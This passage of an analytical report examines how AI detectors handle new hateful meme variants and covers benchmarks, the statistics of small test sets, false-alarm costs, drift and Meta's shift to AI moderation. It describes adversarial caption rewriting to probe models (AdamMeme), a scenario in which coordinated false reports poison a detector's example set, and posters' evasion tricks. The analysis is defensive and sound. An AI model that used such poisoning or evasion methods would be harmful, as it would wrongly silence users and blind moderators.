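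The comparison with rival systems is much less convincing. When the training memes came from other kinds, Mod-HATE averaged 44.7% accuracy, MIND 46.9% and RA-HMD 51.8%. Mod-HATE scored 34.9% on racism, so reversing all its answers would have given 65.1%. A system that merely failed to recognise racist memes would be unlikely to score this low. Mod-HATE might have given nearly every meme the rarer label, or the researchers might have set it up wrongly. RA-HMD scored between 63.8% and 81.7% in Mei and colleagues' own cross-dataset tests, although there it could use a vote among stored examples from the new dataset. The rivals' average loss of nearly 20 points is therefore a poor basis for judging RepMD's loss of about two.

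### RepMD on Twitter memes from 2025

Jiang and colleagues collected 500 Twitter memes from each quarter of 2025 to test detection over time. They used 400 from each quarter to build a graph and the other 100 for testing. The table compares results using a graph from the same quarter as the test memes with results using one from the quarter before.

| Test quarter | Model | No graph | Same quarter's graph | Previous quarter's graph |
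|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | GPT-4o | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| April–June | Doubao | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| July–September | GPT-4o | 55% | 66% | 65% |
| July–September | Doubao | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| October–December | GPT-4o | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| October–December | Doubao | 65% | 85% | 85% |

The paper reports that accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points with the older graph. The six changes behind that average (+5, −1, −2 and three zeros) amount to two more correct answers out of 600.

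A test on 100 memes is too small to measure a difference like this. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* memes right, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary between random test sets, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For 80 correct out of 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of 71% to 87%. The interval narrows slowly as the test set grows.

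| Test memes | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Both graphs were tested on the same memes, so they can be compared somewhat more precisely by counting how many answers changed and in which direction. The largest difference was GPT-4o's gain of five. Even if only five answers changed, all from wrong to right, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in 16. The same gain would be weaker evidence still if 15 answers had improved and ten had got worse. A real loss of two or three points could also have gone unnoticed.

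Doubao's accuracy and F1 are identical with the old and new graphs in all three quarters, which would be very unlikely if the graph affected its answers. All its accuracies are also multiples of five, as they would be in a test on 20 memes. The paper gives a p-value of 0.020 for the difference between the two sets of results, which makes no sense for identical scores. Until someone explains these patterns, GPT-4o's results are safer to use. They suggest that a graph helps and that one from the previous quarter may help about as much as a current one.

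On the same memes, RA-HMD's accuracy was 44.9%, 51.5% and 55.2% with examples from the same quarter, and between 31.2% and 44.1% with older ones. It lost 11 to 14 points when it learned from the previous quarter, but it isn't a good test of the effect of time because it couldn't reliably beat a coin toss even with current examples. These accuracies may be averages over several runs, since a single pass over 100 memes can't produce a figure such as 31.2%.

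The choice of memes probably helped RepMD too. Jiang and colleagues attribute its stability to online groups, such as Minecraft players, whose members copy a few opinion leaders and keep using the same kinds of joke. In one kind, game items stand in for real weapons. The researchers selected memes of this kind, built a graph from some and tested on 50 others, and GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 31 to 47. This test shows how useful the graph is when it already contains the right idea, but not what happens when a group invents a new one.

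Only 5% of RepMD's mistakes involved a completely new design idea, according to the paper. But Jiang and colleagues don't report what share of memes with new ideas RepMD missed, the figure that matters for a new variant. That share could be high. If such memes were 1% of the test and RepMD missed nearly all of them, they could still make up only 5% of its mistakes.

### Rewriting memes to find a model's weak spots

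Waiting for new memes is slow, so Chen and colleagues make harder versions of old ones. Their system, AdamMeme, uses GPT-4o to sort harmful memes by type and state the false belief behind each one. The model under test explains why a meme is harmful, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. GPT-4o then rewrites the caption to make it harder to understand, keeping the image and the false belief, and the model is tested again. If the score falls, AdamMeme tries another meme with a similar message to see whether the weakness is general.

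In adaptive probing, each new test depends on how the model did on the last. In one case, GPT-4o recognised a meme that joked about sexually abusing a goat, but missed the joke when the rewritten caption only hinted at it.

An explanation counts as a failure if it scores below 4. Across 11 models, the failure rate on the original memes ranged from 0.7% for GPT-4o to 51.1% for Qwen-VL-Chat, an older open model. Adding the rewritten memes raised the rates by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Those increases understate the effect of rewriting, because the new rates include all the original memes.

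GPT-4o's lead is somewhat doubtful because GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers and scored the results. Human experts who scored more than 600 answers found a failure rate of 20%, compared with 24% from the automatic scorer, so the scorer was reasonably close but a little strict. A rewritten caption may also lose the original insult, in which case a model that detects no harm is right. The method also doesn't measure false alarms, because it drops memes it classifies as harmless.

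A team can borrow the idea and have moderators check the results. For the snail memes, it could remove "Veldian", "salt" or both from "Another Veldian has moved in. Fetch the salt" and ask the moderators whether each version still breaks the rule. If the detector stops flagging a version that the moderators still reject, it depends on the words that were removed.

### A test plan for a new variant

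Combining the date and template splits gives the most useful test. The team picks a cut-off day soon after the variant appears, then takes all the labelled examples from before that day and all the test memes from after it. It removes altered copies of the examples from the test and divides the remaining snail memes by whether their picture appears in the examples. The team settles the rule, the prompt and the threshold before seeing any test results.

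The report should then give recall separately for each group. These figures are invented:

| Harmful memes posted after the cut-off | Number | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older kinds of hateful meme | 900 | 720 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| Snail memes on the familiar doorstep photograph | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Snail memes on other pictures | 40 | 10 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
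| All | 1,000 | 784 | 78% | 76% to 81% |

The detector misses three-quarters of the snail memes that use a new picture, even though its overall recall is 78%. A test with only 40 such memes is enough to reveal a failure this large. The team also needs harmless snail posts from after the cut-off so that it can count false alarms.

One run isn't enough, because the result may depend on which eight examples the team labelled, as it did for OPT-30B on HarM. If the team has 40 labelled posts from before the cut-off, it can divide them into five sets of eight, each with four harmful and four harmless posts, and run the test with each set. Suppose recall on the new pictures is 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%. The average is 25%, but a team with only eight labels would get one of these five results without knowing which, so the report should also give the range.

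The same test memes should also be run through the old detector, and through the new one with the rule but no examples. If the old detector already catches 50 of the 60 doorstep memes, then 90% recall, or 54 memes, means the eight examples have added only four catches.

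## Acting on a new variant before it has spread

On a live platform, harmful posts are so rare that even a good detector flags more harmless posts than harmful ones. People also keep viewing a new variant while a team prepares to detect it, so an accurate update to the detector can arrive too late to prevent much harm.

### False alarms in a million posts

Suppose a million new posts include 200 that use the snail meme to attack Veldians. The detector, which has a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would catch 130 of them but also flag 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless posts. Only 1.3% of its flags would be correct, so a platform that removed everything it flagged would delete about 77 harmless posts for every harmful one.

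These assumptions aren't pessimistic. With Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the harmful posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, and its precision implies it flagged about 1.5% of the harmless ones. Mod-HATE would probably do far worse. Its AUROC on HarM was 73.4%, so if the scores of harmful and harmless memes followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 7% of harmful memes at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is a little unfair to Mod-HATE, because most ordinary posts are easier to recognise as harmless than HarM's harmless memes.

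Two hundred in a million is also a high rate for one variant. *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement* (Glenday, 2021) reported that all hate speech accounted for 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Facebook, or about 550 in a million, although this counts views and not posts. If one new variant made up 1% of this, a million posts would contain five or six examples. The detector would catch three or four and still flag about 10,000 harmless posts.

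### Ways to cut the false alarms

The table shows what happens to the same million posts under different arrangements. The first row repeats the figures above, and the other rows depend on assumptions explained below the table.

| Arrangement | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 130 | 9,998 | 1.3% | None |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | None |
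| Similarity filter, then detector | 117 | 2,000 | 5.5% | None |
| Detector, then human review | 117 | 200 | 37% | 28 hours |
| Filter, detector, then human review | 105 | 40 | 72% | 6 hours |

A stricter threshold requires no extra work and takes effect immediately, but it lowers recall. If the detector's scores follow bell curves fitted to its original results, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce recall from 65% to 35%. At 0.01%, the detector would catch only 31 harmful posts, and about three-quarters of its flags would still be wrong.

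A similarity filter sends the detector only the posts that resemble a stored example, such as any post with a snail in it. In the table, the assumed pass rates are 90% for harmful posts and 2% for harmless ones. The detector's assumed false-alarm rate on the posts that pass is 10% rather than 1%, because the harmless ones are mostly near misses, such as parcel jokes and news reports. This gives 2,000 false alarms instead of 200. The filter also removes 20 harmful posts before the detector can score them, probably those with a new picture and new words.

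Human review eliminates the most false alarms. The table assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful posts in their queue and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones. Even at that 2% error rate, they remove more harmless posts than harmful ones unless the filter has shortened the queue. The review times assume ten seconds a post, but HarM's annotators each spent about eight and a half minutes on a meme. At that speed, the longer queue would take more than 1,400 hours.

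### Running costs

Kmainasi and colleagues paid 80 cents for each labelled meme. At that price, reviewing all 10,128 flags would cost about $8,100, or $69 for each harmful post removed. With the filter, the review would cost about $1,700, or $16 for each harmful post removed.

Assuming a prompted vision-language model costs a twentieth of a cent per post, checking a million posts in this example costs $500 without the filter and $10 with it. The filter needs an embedding of every post, but a platform can compute these once and reuse them for every variant. A tuned adapter should cost less per post than a prompt.

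Costs and review workloads are a thousand times larger on a platform with a billion posts a day. Running the model without the filter would cost $500,000 a day. Reviewing its flags would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts, or about 735 with the filter. A platform could hardly afford this for one variant, let alone dozens, so it would also have to raise the threshold or narrow the filter.

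### Where the time goes

The delay runs from the variant's first appearance to the update, and the variant may appear well before anyone at the platform knows about it. These invented timetables show how the steps might add up.

| Step | Six-hour update | Two-day update | Six-week update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the variant | 2 hours | 24 hours | 10 days |
| Labelling examples | 1 hour | 8 hours | 20 days |
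| Adapting the detector | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4 days |
| Testing it | 1 hour 45 minutes | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Review and approval | 1 hour | 6 hours | 3 days |

Few-shot methods mainly shorten labelling and adapting, which take 24 of the 42 days in the slowest timetable but only 12 of the 48 hours in the two-day one. Once a team needs only eight labels, noticing the variant may well take longer than any other step.

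A platform that waits for user reports will usually notice a new variant later than one that searches for harmful posts itself. Users can report a meme only after seeing it, and people in a group that enjoys the meme may never report it. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* describes Meta's move in January 2025 away from proactive enforcement against hateful content and towards acting on user reports. Meta rejects the claim that its changes caused a rise in antisemitism.

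### How many views an update prevents

A simple model puts a value on speed. Suppose the daily views of a variant halve every *h* days from the moment it appears. After *d* days, a share of 2^(−d/h) of its lifetime views is still to come. An update released then, with recall *r*, prevents

share of views prevented = r × 2^(−d/h).

If a variant's daily views halve each day and the update takes two days, a quarter of its total views are still to come, and a detector with 65% recall prevents 65% of that quarter, or 16% of the total. The table gives the results for three half-lives, all at 65% recall. Six weeks is also Meta's estimate for setting up a new rule with Few-Shot Learner.

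| Views halve every | Update after six hours | After two days | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 55% | 16% | 0% |
| Week | 63% | 53% | 1% |
| 30 days | 65% | 62% | 25% |

Cutting the delay from two days to six hours helps a great deal with a meme that fades within days, but hardly at all with one that lasts for months. An update that takes six weeks achieves almost nothing unless the variant is long-lived.

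In the model, with the two-day timetable and a half-life of one day, noticing the variant sooner helps more than adapting to it faster. Cutting the adapting time from four hours to zero raises the share of views prevented from 16% to 18%. Halving the time it takes to notice the variant instead raises the share to 23%.

A detector that takes longer to build may be more accurate. Suppose a team can build a few-shot detector with 65% recall in two days, or a conventional one with 90% recall in six weeks. The few-shot detector prevents more views unless the half-life is longer than about 85 days. The team can also release the few-shot detector first and replace it with the conventional one when that is ready. With a half-life of 30 days, this prevents 72% of views, compared with 62% for the few-shot detector alone and 34% for the conventional one alone.

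The same reasoning applies to spending longer on labels or prompts. Waiting another *t* days prevents more views only if it multiplies recall by more than 2^(t/h). With a half-life of a week, one more day has to raise recall from 60% to at least 66%. With a half-life of a day, it has to double recall. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which are the main reason for testing. A team in a hurry could release the detector early and have people check every flag until the tests are finished.

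### What the old detector already catches

The formula gives the update too much credit if the old detector already catches some of the new posts. If the old detector's recall on the variant is *r*₀, the update adds only

(r − r₀) × 2^(−d/h).

Suppose *r*₀ is 40%, the new recall is 65% and the half-life is a week. Updating after two days raises the share of views prevented from 40% to 60.5%, a gain of 20.5 points. The gain would be 53 points if *r*₀ were zero. Updating after six weeks adds 0.4 points.

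In the test plan described earlier, the new detector caught only four more of the 60 memes on the familiar doorstep photograph than the old one, so even an instant update would prevent only another 6.7% of views of these memes. The old detector is unlikely to do as well on a coded symbol such as the snail emoji, so updates for new codes deserve priority over updates for familiar pictures. Hash matching can raise *r*₀ within minutes by blocking exact copies while the team works on the rest.

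### Estimating how long a variant lasts

The half-lives in the table are assumptions. A team can estimate the real one from the number of views in two periods of the same length:

h = days between the periods ÷ log₂(earlier views ÷ later views).

If a variant gets 80,000 views in one week and 20,000 in the week that starts 14 days later, its views have halved twice, so *h* is 7 days.

The Christchurch video gives a rough idea of how fast interest can fade after a sudden event. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, a third of all the items related to the attack that it eventually reported removing. If removals had followed one exponential curve, the half-life would have been about 1.7 days, and 44% of them would have happened after the first two days. But these figures count removals, not views, and the eventual total may include material other than the video, so the true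 half-life could have been shorter.

Other memes last much longer. The Happy Merchant, for example, must have outlived many of the variants that Qu and colleagues traced. A single post usually fades faster than its variant, because people keep posting new copies. A team that uses a typical post's half-life in the formula will therefore underestimate how much a late update can still help.

### Where the model fails

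In the model, a variant's views peak on its first day, but many variants presumably start small and grow. Suppose a variant's daily views double from 1,000 to 16,000 over five days, then halve each day until they are back to 1,000. After two days, 93% of the views are still to come, whereas the formula, with a half-life of one day, would give 25%. When a variant is still growing, an early update is therefore worth more than the formula implies, and a team that notices the variant in its first days has more time than it might think.

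Memes can also become popular again, as the catchphrase about a 3,000-year-old land promise did when people turned it into AI-generated videos. If 30% of a variant's views come during a revival months later, even an update that takes six weeks and has 65% recall prevents about 20% of the variant's total views, provided it still works on the revived version.

Recall may fall as posters change the meme. If it halves every *a* days after the update, the share of views prevented is multiplied by *a* ÷ (*a* + *h*). If *a* is two weeks and the half-life *h* is one week, that factor is two-thirds, so a two-day update prevents about 36% of views instead of 53%.

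Finally, the model counts views, but recall is the share of posts caught, so a detector could catch 65% of the posts and still miss the few that most people saw. In CyberWell's sample, one Instagram account's share of the views was more than three times its share of the posts. CyberWell told the Oversight Board in October 2026 that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings. If so, the share of views prevented would be lower than the detector's recall.

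### Wrongful removals also cost views

A harmless post that is removed by mistake loses part of its audience while it waits for an appeal. If its daily views halve every *h* days, and the platform removes it immediately and restores it after *d* days, it loses 1 − 2^(−d/h) of its total views. With a half-life of one day and a two-day appeal, it loses 75%.

During Brazil's 2026 election, Meta promised human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. With the same one-day half-life, a post would lose about 6% of its views to a two-hour delay. Few users can expect such a quick review, but a platform could offer it for posts that a detector flags in its first few days, when mistakes are most likely.

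### Watching for drift

After releasing an update, the team has to check whether it still works. Precision is fairly easy to track, because people can check a random sample of the flags. If 72% of removals were correct at first, the figure measured in a weekly sample of 50 would vary by about six points by chance. A drop to 50% would almost certainly show up, but a drop to 65% might not.

Recall is much harder to track. In the first example, the detector missed 70 harmful posts among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read around 14,000 unflagged posts to find one of them. Sampling only the unflagged posts that pass the similarity filter makes this manageable. About one in 290 of those is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 should contain three or four. The sample can't include the 20 harmful posts that the filter rejected, and the team will probably learn about those only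 from user reports and specialist groups.

The numbers can change because the labels have changed, even if the detector hasn't got worse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a real fault in the last quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. In the same quarter, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but this was at least partly a change in the labels, because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

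News events can also change the numbers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026 because of real-world events.

Two regular checks help to tell these causes apart:

- The team runs the detector every week on the same few hundred stored posts. If its answers change, someone has changed the software or the prompt, or something has broken.
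- Reviewers relabel a fixed set of old posts every few months without seeing the earlier labels. If their answers change, the reviewers are applying the rule differently.

If neither changes but precision or recall falls on new posts, the posts themselves have probably changed, and the team needs new examples.

### Removing old examples

An example can keep causing false alarms after the meme it came from has faded. To find such examples, a team can rerun the detector on last month's posts, leaving out each example in turn. Suppose the photograph of a family with snail emojis over their faces led to three correct flags and 40 false alarms. If the detector catches the same three posts without the photograph, the team should remove it. Otherwise, the team could keep it but send the posts it matches to a reviewer.

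Archiving an old example is better than deleting it, because the meme may return. The archive should record the date, the reason for the label and the version of the rule the labeller used. If the variant returns, the team can restore the example in minutes and skip most of the timetable above.

A policy change can make many labelled examples out of date at once. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Examples labelled under the old rules could cause the detector to remove posts that the new rules permit. A written rule in a prompt is easy to edit, but someone also has to relabel the examples that go with it, or they will contradict the new rule.

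### Guarding against false reports

If user reports could add examples directly, people could attack the detector by reporting harmless posts. A hundred accounts might report a politician's campaign image as a snail meme. If the image entered the example set with a harmful label, the detector could start flagging similar campaign posts.

The basic safeguard is to treat reports as suggestions and never as labels. A hundred reports from one coordinated group should move a post up the review queue, but they are almost no evidence of whether it breaks the rule. Before adding a reviewed post to the set, the team can run the detector on last week's posts with and without the new example, and check every post flagged only when it is included. In this case, a batch of campaign images among those posts would reveal the attack.

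The system needs a way to act on successful appeals automatically, because requiring two reviewers to agree isn't enough. Meta had that rule when its staff listed the Colombian police cartoon by mistake, and nearly every user who appealed won. The system could, for instance, suspend any example once five appeals against its matches have succeeded, then send it to a person to check. At that success rate, the cartoon would probably have come off the list after five or six appeals.

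### When posters adapt again

Posters whose memes are removed because of a new detector may change them again. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes several current tricks, which need different responses.

Some Arabic posts have slightly altered letters or dots between words. Software can often remove the dots and restore the standard letters before the text reaches the detector, so the team may not need new labels.

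Some posters attach a comedy label or an educational disclaimer to an antisemitic post. This would exploit the snail rule's exception for posts that report on or criticise the meme. The team could add a sentence to the rule saying that a disclaimer alone doesn't make a post a report, with two examples: a harmful post that has a disclaimer and a genuine news report.

Comments are harder to judge because their meaning may depend on the post above them. Users praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy" under a report about murdered Israeli embassy workers. A detector that processes only the comment may miss the meaning, however many labelled examples it has. The engineers have to include the original post in the input, so each check takes more computation.

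These cases come from a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, and they don't show how often the tricks work. A team can check this for its own detector by tracking whether the posts the detector misses increasingly use the same trick after an update.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy each system only after the system had consistently performed better than existing methods. Meta said the systems can adapt to rapidly changing code words and emoji meanings, and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages.

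That last ability is what a team needs for a new variant. But the test results in the announcement cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, not hateful memes. Meta says that in those tests the AI found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement also says that Meta now focuses its proactive searches on illegal and severe material such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, so an ordinary racist meme may not be a priority for these systems.

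Wallace cites a Financial Times report that by June language models were doing about half of the reviews at Meta that people would previously have done. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation before the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that, according to the same report, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to better quality. Also according to the report, Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. Those decisions provide plenty of labels, but none for a code that has only just appeared.

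### How to read Meta's figures

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. Both figures are relative to people's results, so outsiders can't calculate precision or recall from them without knowing how many mistakes people make.

The models can also make fewer mistakes than people on average but more on a particular group of posts. Suppose they make 20% fewer mistakes than people on nine-tenths of posts and 50% more on the remaining tenth, perhaps those in less common languages. If people make mistakes equally often on both groups, the models make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people, or 13% fewer overall.

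A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer mistakes overall. If the models make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but the number of decisions rises by more than 15%, the total number of mistakes goes up.

Meta's other figures have similar limits. According to the enforcement report, average precision in mid-2026 was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve of the posts that Meta acted on didn't break its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people check samples of those posts and that the measure covers most types of enforcement. The average could therefore hide frequent mistakes on hateful memes. If hateful memes made up 1% of the actions and half of those actions were wrong, the average would fall by less than half a point.

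Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. This is a much easier target to meet, because most posts never come close to breaking a rule. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025: more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, or over 570,000 a day in total.

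A platform can also reduce its mistakes by removing less. Engadget reports that Facebook removed far fewer posts for hateful content after Meta cut back its proactive enforcement. In *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Because Meta changed its rules and its methods, neither figure shows whether its detectors got better or worse.

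### Staff complaints and Meta's reply

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from several unnamed Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. In *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the employees are reported as saying that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly takes down many posts. One employee said that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster than people. Another said that it had become very hard to reach anyone who could correct an error in a complicated case.

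The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The count may have risen partly because more people knew to contact the group. Nobody has shown how many of these cases involved AI. Meta said that most of the takedowns in Brazil complied with court orders or electoral rules.

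Meta called claims of political bias "baseless" and said everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules. It repeated its figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, and said users can appeal. It also said it had introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. This is a sensible use of human review, but it works only while Meta still employs moderators who know the dialects.

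Wallace describes one undisputed error, in which Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a day of action in October. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said that its automated protections had wrongly reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. The suspension was a response to the account's behaviour, not a misread meme, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the new language models. It does show that an automatic mistake can happen at a very bad time, since the account went down at the height of the event.

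Meta says that people still make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. But *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If similar models judge the post and the appeal, the second may repeat the first's mistake, which would make appeals a poor way to find bad examples.

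### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Soon after Meta announced its plan in March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that safeguards have to keep pace with fast-moving crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results and regularly audit the systems' actual performance.

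On 1 October, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models in moderation. The inquiry will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. Most outside researchers lack this access. The Board asked for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how well the models handle images and less common languages, and how to audit them.

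The Board's questions don't cover how quickly a system learns to recognise a new code or meme. Outsiders could measure part of this without access to the system. They would record when a variant first appears, check public copies every few hours, and note when the platform starts to remove them. They would also need to track similar but harmless posts, since a platform could remove every copy within hours by deleting every post with a snail in it, harmful or not.
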